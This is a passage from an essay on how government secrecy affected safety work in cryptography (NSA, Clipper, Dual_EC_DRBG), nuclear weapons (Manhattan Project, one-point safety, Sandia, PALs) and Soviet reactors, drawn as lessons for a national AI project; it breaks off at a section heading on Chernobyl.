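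The government could also impose secrecy orders on patents, as it had during the Second World War. In 1978 it imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and another on a group of private inventors in Seattle. After public protests, officials withdrew both within months.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In 1979 he warned publicly that open research could help foreign governments protect their messages and read American ones. A study group of academics and officials proposed in 1981 that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. In 1982 Inman told scientists that they would face a "tidal wave" of public anger if they didn't cooperate and their work then harmed national security.

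The voluntary scheme seems to have restrained the field only slightly. CRYPTO, an annual cryptography conference, started the same year and became one of the main places to publish new attacks. The NSA sometimes objected. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and Xerox complied. But a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Biham and Shamir later broke a version of one of the ciphers in it. Nobody can count the papers that researchers abandoned or never started because they expected an objection from the NSA.

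The US government had particular trouble controlling research by foreigners. In 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a method that Shamir and two colleagues in Israel had developed for proving one's identity without revealing a secret. They had already presented it at conferences, and the government soon lifted the order, reportedly after the NSA intervened.

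### Flaws in the Clipper chip and Dual_EC_DRBG

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the police listen in with legal authorization. The NSA had designed its cipher, Skipjack, and classified it. Each call began with a packet of data from which officials could recover the key, and the receiving chip would not work unless the packet passed a check.

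Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found in 1994 that the 16-bit check was too short. A random fake packet had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, so a computer could produce an acceptable fake in less than an hour. The caller could then use Skipjack without the police being able to recover the key. Blaze did this without knowing how Skipjack worked, using a prototype the NSA had given him for testing. An AI researcher who can only query a model may likewise find a flaw that its developers missed.

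The secret design had a basic mistake in the mechanism that was supposed to give the police access, but its cipher, Skipjack, held up better. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, outside experts found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds but not on the full cipher.

Dual_EC_DRBG did more damage because the weakness was probably deliberate. It is a random-number generator, a program that produces the unpredictable numbers computers use to make cryptographic keys. Anyone who can predict its output can work out the keys. The NSA promoted it, and the US standards agency, NIST, included it in a standard in 2006.

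The generator uses two public points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number, *s*, that changes at every step. It multiplies *s* by *Q* to get the output and by *P* to get the next secret number. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. If whoever chose the points started with a number *d* and set *P* = *d*·*Q*, however, that person can multiply an output by *d*:

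d · (s · Q) = s · (d · Q) = s · P

The result reveals the next secret number, which determines all later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but an eavesdropper who knows *d* can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possible back door in 2007. They couldn't prove that anyone knew *d*, and NIST kept the generator in its standard. In 2013, documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had planted the weakness. NIST then advised against using the generator and later removed it. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million from the NSA to make the generator the default in one of its products.

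A back door can also serve someone other than its builder. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper discovered unauthorized changes in its firewall software, which used Dual_EC_DRBG. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues (2016) found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q*, and so could have decrypted customers' traffic if they knew the matching *d*.

Open research didn't protect these customers in time. Shumow and Ferguson had published a clear warning eight years earlier, but companies kept relying on NIST's approval. Outside criticism is much less useful when the people who set the standards don't act on it.

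### How far ahead the secret agencies were

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| RSA or its special case | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years and 5 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |
| A weakness in the hash function SHA-0 | By 1995 | 1998 | About 3 years |

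The last row concerns SHA-0, a function the NSA designed for checking that nobody has altered a file. In 1995 the NSA replaced it with a slightly different version, SHA-1, without explaining what was wrong with the original. Two French researchers found the flaw three years later. Outsiders eventually broke SHA-1 as well.

The table can include only secrets that agencies have revealed or that outsiders have identified, so it may understate the insiders' lead. It also leaves out discoveries outsiders made first. Ellis admits that the closed community hadn't anticipated one major class of public-key schemes, although these proved weak.

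These cases show that secrecy does not always prevent good safety research. The NSA had many excellent mathematicians, a large budget and a long-term purpose, and IBM's designers could act on what they knew. A national AI project with similar advantages could stay ahead of outside researchers for years on some problems. If it released its models abroad, its best safety methods might even protect foreign users, as the S-boxes did.

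Foreign developers wouldn't benefit unless the project shared the methods themselves. Like the engineers who designed FEAL, they would be building their own systems without knowing about a danger that insiders already understood. This could be worse in AI, because a badly designed cipher mainly harms the people who use it, while a dangerous AI system could also harm people in the country that withheld the warning.

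An intelligence agency has a strong incentive to withhold such warnings. The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so it can benefit more from a weakness in a foreign cipher if nobody repairs it. With DES, it accepted protection against a subtle attack and argued for a key that was easier to guess. A government would gain less from letting a rival lose control of an AI system. But safety researchers also find jailbreaks and hidden flaws, and a government might well want to keep those in a rival's model for its own use.

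### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

AI companies have started finding cryptographic weaknesses themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two AI-assisted attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved on an existing attack against a simplified version of AES, the successor to DES. Neither affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both.

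The cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the new ability because the world was choosing new cryptographic schemes to resist quantum computers, and this was a good time to find out which ones were weak (quoted in Willison, 2026). Green also explained, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), how outsiders can verify such work. With a complete attack like the one on HAWK, the company can hand over the code and let anyone check that it recovers keys. Subtler results need mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, but a human expert still has to make sure that the proof answers the right question.

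The companies treated their next findings very differently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

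Britain heard about the discovery from Washington. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said his agency had learned of it through classified channels, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use, but he wouldn't identify the algorithms. He referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. The British government thus got an early warning, while British academics got only a public statement with no technical details.

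This secrecy is easier to defend than GCHQ's. Organizations may take years to replace the weak codes, and publishing an attack could help criminals and hostile states in the meantime. Users can also adopt the existing post-quantum standards without knowing what the flaw is. Whitehouse estimated that these standards protect about 70% of British internet traffic. But a hospital or bank that can't replace everything at once would benefit from knowing which algorithms to replace first.

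According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the administration also asked the companies to pause the research itself, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The companies had been discussing their faster-than-expected progress with officials since the summer. Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026).

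The same sources said the NSA was considering stricter rules, under which people in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first. Inman's scheme had let authors ignore the agency's advice, while a clearance requirement would limit who could do the research. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

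On 8 December the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was protecting the companies from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It didn't say whether it had asked the companies to pause their research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

If both the reports and the NSA's statement are accurate, this is a narrow example of relative slowdown. The companies stopped looking for weaknesses in cryptography but continued to build more powerful models. The pause also slowed capabilities research to some extent, because breaking codes is itself a dangerous capability, but other developers' models will acquire the same ability. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only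 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers find the same weaknesses, defenders will have lost time they could have spent looking for others.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how companies do this work and who sees the results. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. He also doubted whether the NSA could be trusted with it, because outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots" (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). Nothing public suggests that the agency has misused these discoveries, but after Dual_EC_DRBG, foreign users have good reason to want someone outside the agency to confirm that it hasn't.

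Outsiders might be able to confirm a weakness without the method being published. If a company can fully break a code, they could send it a new public key and see whether it returns the matching private key. This test wouldn't work if the weakness only makes an attack somewhat faster, and the companies' reassurances don't rule that out. In that case, experts with security clearances from several countries could examine the work, although the public would have to trust them.

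Clearances would affect foreign researchers most. Under the proposed rules, American AI companies would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict some research to American staff. According to one of Reuters' sources, the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to see it.

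## Nuclear weapons secrecy and weapon safety

Academics eventually built an open field of cryptography that rivaled the secret agencies, but nuclear weapon design never had such a community. The US government built the first atomic bombs itself, and a 1946 law gave it control of nearly all the technology. Nuclear weapons are therefore the closest precedent for a nationalized AI project. Safety and performance work both took place in secret, so this history mainly shows how the two fared inside the project.

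### Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, insisted on strict compartmentalization. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project enriched uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. William Wilcox, a chemist at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, recalled that staff were threatened with imprisonment if they called uranium anything but its codename, "Tuballoy" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview*, 2006). The secrecy was not perfect. One recruit from Princeton told the oral history archive Manhattan Project Voices that friends in classified work wouldn't tell him what Oak Ridge was for, but advised him to look through recent chemistry journals, where he read about the discovery of nuclear fission.

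The rules were different at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, where scientists could discuss the whole problem with one another, including at a weekly colloquium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded Groves to allow this, and in return the army tightly controlled what left the site. Before the laboratory opened, the lack of a single site had "seriously hampered" even the early design work, according to an official history quoted in *Los Alamos Science* (1983). Contact with the rest of the project remained poor. In May 1943 a review committee noted that Los Alamos had learned of uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, somewhat by accident.

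Even inside Los Alamos, some staff didn't know what their work was for. The physicist Richard Feynman took over a group that used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a 1975 talk, Feynman recalled that the army had told these young engineers nothing, and that they had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose of the work, the group invented better methods and solved nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Not all of the improvement came from the explanation, because the previous supervisor had neglected the work and the group also learned to run several problems at once. Still, compartmentalization had evidently slowed work on the bomb's performance as well as on safety.

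### The danger at Oak Ridge

The safety problem at Oak Ridge was the risk of a criticality accident, an unplanned chain reaction that starts when too much uranium-235 comes together. The radiation can kill people nearby. Water increases the danger because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily.

According to Feynman, Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to find out why. The army objected because it wanted to keep information from Los Alamos in one place. When Segrè arrived, he saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium dissolved in water, and they planned to handle purified uranium the same way. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much, but it didn't know that a much smaller amount would be dangerous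 in water.

Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities of uranium, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found more hazards than Segrè had, including boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. An officer wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people couldn't follow such rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel in charge thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then set up their own groups to do the calculations and began redesigning their plants.

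Other sources support the outline of this story. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* records that Feynman worked briefly in nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* adds that Y-12 was storing enriched uranium solution in drums of 300 to 3,000 gallons, in potentially unsafe arrangements. It draws on James Gleick's biography of Feynman and a local newspaper article. The Park Service and Explore Oak Ridge accounts are both secondary, and Feynman was reconstructing conversations from 30 years earlier.

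A later accident confirms the hazard but makes Feynman's claim that the plant "would have blown up" look exaggerated. In June 1958 someone at Y-12 added wash water to a uranium solution and started a chain reaction. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in the vessel, about an eighth of the 20 kg he remembered the army saying a bomb would need. The accident irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived, and did not destroy the plant.

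Secrecy also caused only part of the danger. In a history included in the training manual *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992), Los Alamos physicist Hugh Paxton wrote that engineers had to design the wartime plants without guidance on criticality, because the necessary experiments required enriched uranium and plutonium that didn't yet exist. Nobody could have given Oak Ridge precise limits in 1943. But Los Alamos scientists already understood the effect of water and could calculate rough limits quickly once they knew how Oak Ridge worked. Compartmentalization had kept them apart from the Oak Ridge staff who were creating the hazard.

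Los Alamos had four criticality accidents between July 1945 and May 1946. Open discussion had given the scientists involved a good knowledge of the physics, but nobody had made them apply it. *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) blames weak controls and a disregard for procedure. In August 1945, a researcher working without a partner received a fatal dose while stacking metal bricks around a plutonium sphere. Nine months later, Louis Slotin agreed on the spur of the moment to demonstrate a similar experiment to a colleague. A piece of the assembly slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory stopped assembling such experiments by hand only after this accident, when it started building equipment to run them by remote control.

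### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it. The Act also defined a category of information, "restricted data", covering the design of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Such information is secret from the moment somebody creates it, a principle lawyers call "born secret". This may apply even to information that a private citizen works out without government help. The original penalties for disclosing restricted data with intent to harm the United States included death.

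American AI research has no equivalent of the rule that makes nuclear weapons information secret from birth. Ordinary classification applies to information that the government produces, owns or controls, so a company's own safety methods normally fall outside it. If Congress extended the nuclear rule to AI, a foreign student in Boston could devise a way of detecting deceptive models and be forbidden to show it to her supervisor. Such a rule might not survive a constitutional challenge. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, before any higher court had settled the constitutional question.

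The Act did let the commission release information that it judged safe to publish, and knowledge about avoiding criticality accidents gradually became public. By 1973 the University of New Mexico was sponsoring a course on preventing them. In 2000 three American and three Russian specialists published a joint history of such accidents, *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues). Engineers could explain how to store uranium safely without revealing how a modern warhead works, but warhead safety was harder to discuss in public.

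### The break with Britain

British scientists helped start the bomb project, and about two dozen of them worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war, but most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement when they passed the 1946 Act. The Act ended nearly all exchange of information about weapons, even with Britain.

The break did not stop Britain from getting the bomb. In January 1947, a small group of ministers decided to build one, and Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The break also failed to protect the most important secrets from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission at Los Alamos, had already passed them to Moscow, and the Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949. Supporters of secrecy could fairly reply that Fuchs learned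 so much because Los Alamos admitted foreigners and let its scientists talk freely. But excluding the British would not have ended the spying, because two Americans at the laboratory, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also spied for Moscow.

Britain had to repeat expensive work, and for a while its weapons were less safe. In early 1958 the Royal Air Force received Violet Club, a bomb whose hollow uranium core could have produced a nuclear explosion if a crash or fire crushed it. To prevent this, the designers filled the core with steel balls, but the ground crew had to drain them out before take-off, so the bomber flew without that protection. Britain had rushed Violet Club into service as a stopgap, so haste was partly to blame. After a new agreement in July 1958 restored the exchange of weapon designs, Britain replaced its early high-yield bombs with one based on an American warhead.

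Some cooperation on safety continued in the meantime. In 1948 the two governments agreed to exchange information on nine subjects, including health and safety but not weapons. The later agreement depended on British progress, because the 1957 tests helped convince Washington that Britain had something to offer. A country without a frontier AI company of its own might find it harder to negotiate renewed cooperation.

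### One-point safety

Most nuclear weapons contain conventional explosives around a core of plutonium or uranium. To set off the weapon, the explosives have to go off in a precisely timed pattern that squeezes the core evenly. A crash, a bullet or a fire might set them off at a single point instead. A weapon is one-point safe if such an accident is extremely unlikely to cause a significant nuclear explosion. In 1968 the Defense Department fixed the standard in numbers:

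P(nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT, given detonation at one point) ≤ 1 / 1,000,000

The conventional explosives can still kill people nearby and scatter plutonium. The standard concerns only the nuclear part of the explosion.

Early bombs had a simpler protection, which was that crews kept the core in a separate capsule and inserted it during flight. In March 1958 a bomber accidentally dropped a bomb without its capsule on Mars Bluff, South Carolina. The bomb's conventional explosives injured six people but could not cause a nuclear explosion. By then the military was adopting weapons with the core sealed inside, because these were lighter and always ready for use. This removed the old protection, so designers had to make the warheads safe in some other way.

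Some weapon designs were not yet safe. In December 1957, a safety test in Nevada called Coulomb-C released nuclear energy equal to about 500 tons of TNT, though it was meant to release almost none. Less than a year later, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing while they negotiated a ban. The designers still had doubts about weapons already in service, and President Eisenhower secretly approved a series of very small experiments. *Hydronuclear Experiments*, a 1987 Los Alamos report by Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt, described them publicly. Los Alamos carried out 35 such experiments underground between January 1960 and August 1961. The scientists began with too little fissile material for a significant reaction, set off the explosives, measured the result and cautiously increased the amount of fissile material. The nuclear energy released by even the largest reaction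 was less than the energy from half a pound of explosive.

So few experiments could not prove a chance of one in a million by themselves. If a failure never occurs in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below roughly

3 / n

If 35 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. Showing by testing alone that the rate is below one in a million would require about three million successes without a failure. The weapons laboratories therefore had to rely on calculations, which outsiders could not check without access to the designs.

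As with DES, secrecy did not prevent good safety work, and that work seems to have succeeded in the accidents that mattered most. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. In both accidents, conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. No American nuclear weapon has ever accidentally produced a nuclear yield.

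To fix a safety problem in the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core. A motor would pull the wire out before use. In some warheads the wire became brittle, so it might have broken and stayed inside. For part of the 1960s, a large share of these warheads might not have worked. Military commanders, who wanted weapons that would always work when ordered, therefore had some reason to be suspicious of new safety devices.

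### The Sandia campaign

One-point safety doesn't protect against an accident that sets off all the detonators together, as a stray electrical signal might. Preventing that was largely the job of Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through several of the steps needed for detonation as it fell. A Sandia engineer, Parker Jones, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

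Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes the campaign that followed, mainly through the engineers Bob Peurifoy, Bill Stevens and Stan Spray. Spray's team burned and crushed weapon parts and found that a fire could create new electrical paths through a charred circuit board, bypassing the safety switches. By 1972 Sandia had developed a better system with three parts:

- A barrier isolates the parts that fire the detonators from stray electricity.
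- "Strong links" in the barrier let power through only after they receive a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
- "Weak links" contain parts essential for detonation and are designed to fail early in a fire, before the strong links or the barrier can give way.

A fire should therefore disable the weapon before its barrier fails. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that many older weapons carried by aircraft did not meet modern safety standards and needed to be replaced or modified. The new system entered service in 1977, but the military was slow to modify older weapons, and some remained on fully fuelled bombers beside their runways.

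Sandia's warning became a public issue in May 1990, when the *Washington Post* reported safety problems with several weapons and the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to the Senate. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed one of the most worrying weapons, a short-range missile called SRAM-A, from bombers on alert. A House committee then asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the whole stockpile.

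The Drell panel reported in December 1990 that, according to new three-dimensional computer calculations, some warheads had a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation than the laboratories had believed. Eighteen years after Sandia developed its system, just over half of the stockpile had it. Only about a quarter had insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire. The panel was particularly concerned about the Navy's new Trident II missile, whose warheads used the more sensitive explosive and sat around a rocket motor that could detonate.

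### Secrecy, budgets and military priorities

The weapons' performance had improved much faster than their safety. The Hiroshima bomb of 1945 released the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and an American test in 1954 released a thousand times as much. The American stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. These figures can't be compared directly with progress in safety, but the government was evidently more eager to deploy new weapons than to repair old ones.

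Secrecy is a poor explanation for the military's choices, because the people making them usually knew about the risks. The Navy chose the more sensitive explosive for Trident II because the safer kind has less energy for its weight and would have meant a shorter range or fewer warheads per missile. The Air Force had to pay for repairs from budgets it preferred to spend on new weapons. The discovery about one-point safety came late because earlier computers could not do the three-dimensional calculations.

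Some failures had even simpler explanations. In a 1973 lecture printed in Schlesser's manual, the safety specialist Roy Reider recalled a series of explosions that had killed six employees at his laboratory about 15 years earlier. The most common shortcoming was a lack of proper operating procedures. Reider had asked for them twice and concluded that he should have done more.

Secrecy made bad choices easier to maintain. Peurifoy and his colleagues could not take their case to the public, and few people outside the government knew enough to support them. Information was poorly shared even within the weapons program. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy was shocked when he read the classified accident reports in 1973, after two decades at Sandia. Cheney acted within weeks of the publicity in 1990, although officials had known about the general problem since 1974. But publicity was not the only reason,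 because the Cold War was ending and taking missiles off alert was a much smaller sacrifice than it would have been a decade earlier.

Military priorities therefore seem to have been the main cause of the delay, and they were less open to criticism because of secrecy. A national AI project could repeat this pattern even if its safety researchers were excellent. The earlier formula assumes that insiders in both fields keep the same share of their output, *i*. Suppose instead that managers favour capabilities, so capabilities researchers inside the project keep 95% of their output but safety researchers inside keep only 70%. If outsiders again keep 40%, capabilities research retains 89.5% of its output and safety research retains 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%. The gap grows from 22 percentage points to 34.5. Measuring output also misses delays in using research, such as the delay after Sandia's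 engineers had produced their solution by 1972.

The Drell panel shows one way to reduce the problem. Its members had security clearances and decades of experience, but they answered to Congress rather than to the military. An AI project could give independent reviewers similar access, but under normal clearance rules most of them would be Americans.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

Sandia also developed permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent a weapon from working without authorization. In late 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little American protection. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, helped promote Sandia's idea for a lock. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries in June 1962, about 18 months after the visit. The engineers who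 developed PALs worked under the same secrecy as those who later waited years for repairs to older bombs, but a president and a congressional committee wanted PALs quickly. The contrast is further evidence that priorities mattered more than secrecy.

A lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible combinations, so a thief who can try them all will eventually open it. If the lock disables the weapon after ten wrong attempts, the thief's chance of guessing the code falls to 10 in 10,000, or one in a thousand. Later PALs limited the number of attempts in this way. The lock also has to sit deep inside the weapon, because a thief could cut off one attached to the outside.

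The United States had an interest in Soviet weapons being equally hard to use without permission. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new locks in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. Telling the Soviets that such locks existed and why they were useful gave away very little, and Soviet engineers could design their own.

The United States was less willing to help China and Pakistan. American and Chinese weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories from 1994 until 1999, when a congressional report accused China of stealing nuclear secrets and the programme ended. Chinese scientists had asked about the weapon locks known as PALs, but the Clinton administration refused to share the technology. After 2001, the United States spent roughly $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons with equipment such as helicopters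 and night-vision goggles, but again withheld PALs. Pakistani officials, for their part, worried that American hardware might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares several such decisions and argues that they depend partly on what the technology requires people to share. A government can explain a simple idea in a speech, as McNaughton did, but a complicated system requires engineers on both sides to exchange practical knowledge over a long period, which exposes more secrets and requires more trust. Scientists who have already worked together can manage this more easily. Political relations also differed in each case, and with so few cases it's hard to separate their effect from that of the technology. Still, general hostility can't fully explain the decisions, because Washington told the Soviet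 Union about PALs only two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

The details of a weapon's lock are sensitive for several reasons. An engineer who explains where to put the lock has to discuss the weapon's firing system. The country receiving advice may have to describe its own design, including its weak points. Anyone who learns exactly how the lock works may also find a way around it, and American weapons in Europe relied on similar locks. A good lock can also make a weapon more useful, because a government that no longer fears theft or mutiny may be more willing to move its weapons closer to a possible war.

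The United States helped France, an ally, in a way designed to limit disclosure. From the 1970s, French scientists described their plans and American scientists told them whether they were on the right track, a practice known as "negative guidance". This can save years of work without handing over a blueprint, but every answer reveals something, and a long series of them can reveal a great deal.

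AI safety methods can raise the same difficulty. A technique that makes a model follow its operators' instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects, but also more useful to an army or a competitor. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025) draws on the history of PALs to argue that the United States may want to make Chinese AI safer for its own protection. But it warns that technical help could advance China's capabilities, and suggests that exchanges about managing risks or reporting incidents may be safer.

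RAND also argues that later cooperation may depend on experts getting to know each other now, and relations between American and Chinese nuclear scientists show how this can work. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces their cooperation to the political opening of the early 1970s. After the official weapons exchange ended, the scientists turned to less sensitive subjects. Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford researchers and Chinese nuclear experts worked on problems such as protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, but specialists from both countries met unofficially outside Beijing in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit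 that helped host the meeting. They met at a nuclear security centre that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

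## Reactor safety in the Soviet Union and the US Navy

The Soviet Union and the US Navy both developed nuclear reactors in secret, so secrecy alone can't explain why their safety records differ. In April 1986 a Soviet power reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, more than two years after tests had revealed a flaw that probably contributed to the explosion. The US Navy has run reactors since the 1950s without any publicly known reactor accident.

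### How a shutdown could raise the power

The fullest account of the Soviet case is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), better known as INSAG-7, which the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published. It contains the views of the agency's safety advisers and a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg.

Chernobyl's reactors were a type called the RBMK. The core was a stack of graphite, 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, with vertical channels for fuel, cooling water and control rods. Graphite slows neutrons, which helps them split uranium. In an RBMK the water mainly absorbs neutrons, so the chain reaction speeds up when steam or graphite takes the water's place. Under some conditions, a rise in power boiled more water, and the extra steam raised the power further.

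Control rods absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction. Most RBMK rods also had a graphite section hanging below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod. But the graphite was shorter than the core, which could make a shutdown backfire:

1. When operators raised a rod completely, its graphite hung in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it.
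2. When they ordered an emergency shutdown, the rod moved down and the graphite pushed this water out, which sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core.
3. The absorbing part entered from the top and slowed the reaction there, but a rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

In a normal shutdown, many rods started partway down and began absorbing neutrons at once, so the power fell. A shutdown was dangerous when operators had raised nearly all the rods. They tracked this with a reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods still in the core, and had to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15. According to calculations made after the accident, a shutdown with a margin of seven would have sped up the chain reaction for the first eight seconds.

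### The warnings before Chernobyl

On 30 November 1975, an RBMK near Leningrad released radioactivity in an accident. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But the following May, experts at the ministry responsible for the design were discussing how to stop the reaction faster, and the Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. Nobody installed one before 1986. Shteynberg's commission concluded that the experts understood the design was at fault, and that the people running other RBMK plants never learned the real causes.

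The other plants did receive new rules, including the minimum margin of 15 rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, later Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the limits were meant to keep the power evenly distributed. IFRF's *Lessons and doubts from the Chernobyl disaster*, which draws on a history by Serhii Plokhy, says that Chernobyl's operators thought the instructions they received after Leningrad were minor because they didn't know what had happened there.

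The flaw in the rods showed up in late 1983 during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. That December, the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

On 2 February 1984, the institute that had designed the reactor sent a letter about the tests to several organizations and the heads of four nuclear plants, including Chernobyl's director, Viktor Brukhanov. An unofficial translation is on the website Forgotten Chernobyl. The letter refers to the institutes only by post-box numbers, which the Soviet Union used to hide their identities, and the translator still can't identify some of them. It describes the effect as a known phenomenon that had never appeared when all the rods went in together. It proposes keeping at least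 some rods partly inserted, with no more than 150 fully raised, and studying a new rod design.

The measurements in the letter gave no assurance that a shutdown was safe with nearly all the rods raised. Physicists compare increases in reactivity with β, the increase beyond which a reactor's power can multiply within a fraction of a second. The largest effect for a single manual rod was only 0.01β, and 24 emergency rods together added only 0.03β. But if 150 fully raised rods had each added 0.01β, the total would have been 1.5β. The real total is harder to calculate, because the rods influence one another and much depends on where in the core the power is concentrated.

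The designers did not change the rods or make the limit of 150 binding. Even a binding limit would have been too weak, because it allowed a margin of only three to five rods, according to Shteynberg's commission.

Chernobyl's director had received the warning, but the crew's operating procedures stayed the same. The operators didn't know that the margin determined whether an emergency shutdown would work. They also had no rule against running the reactor at low power, where it was least stable. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. No alarm sounded if the margin fell too low.

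### The night of the accident and the revised blame

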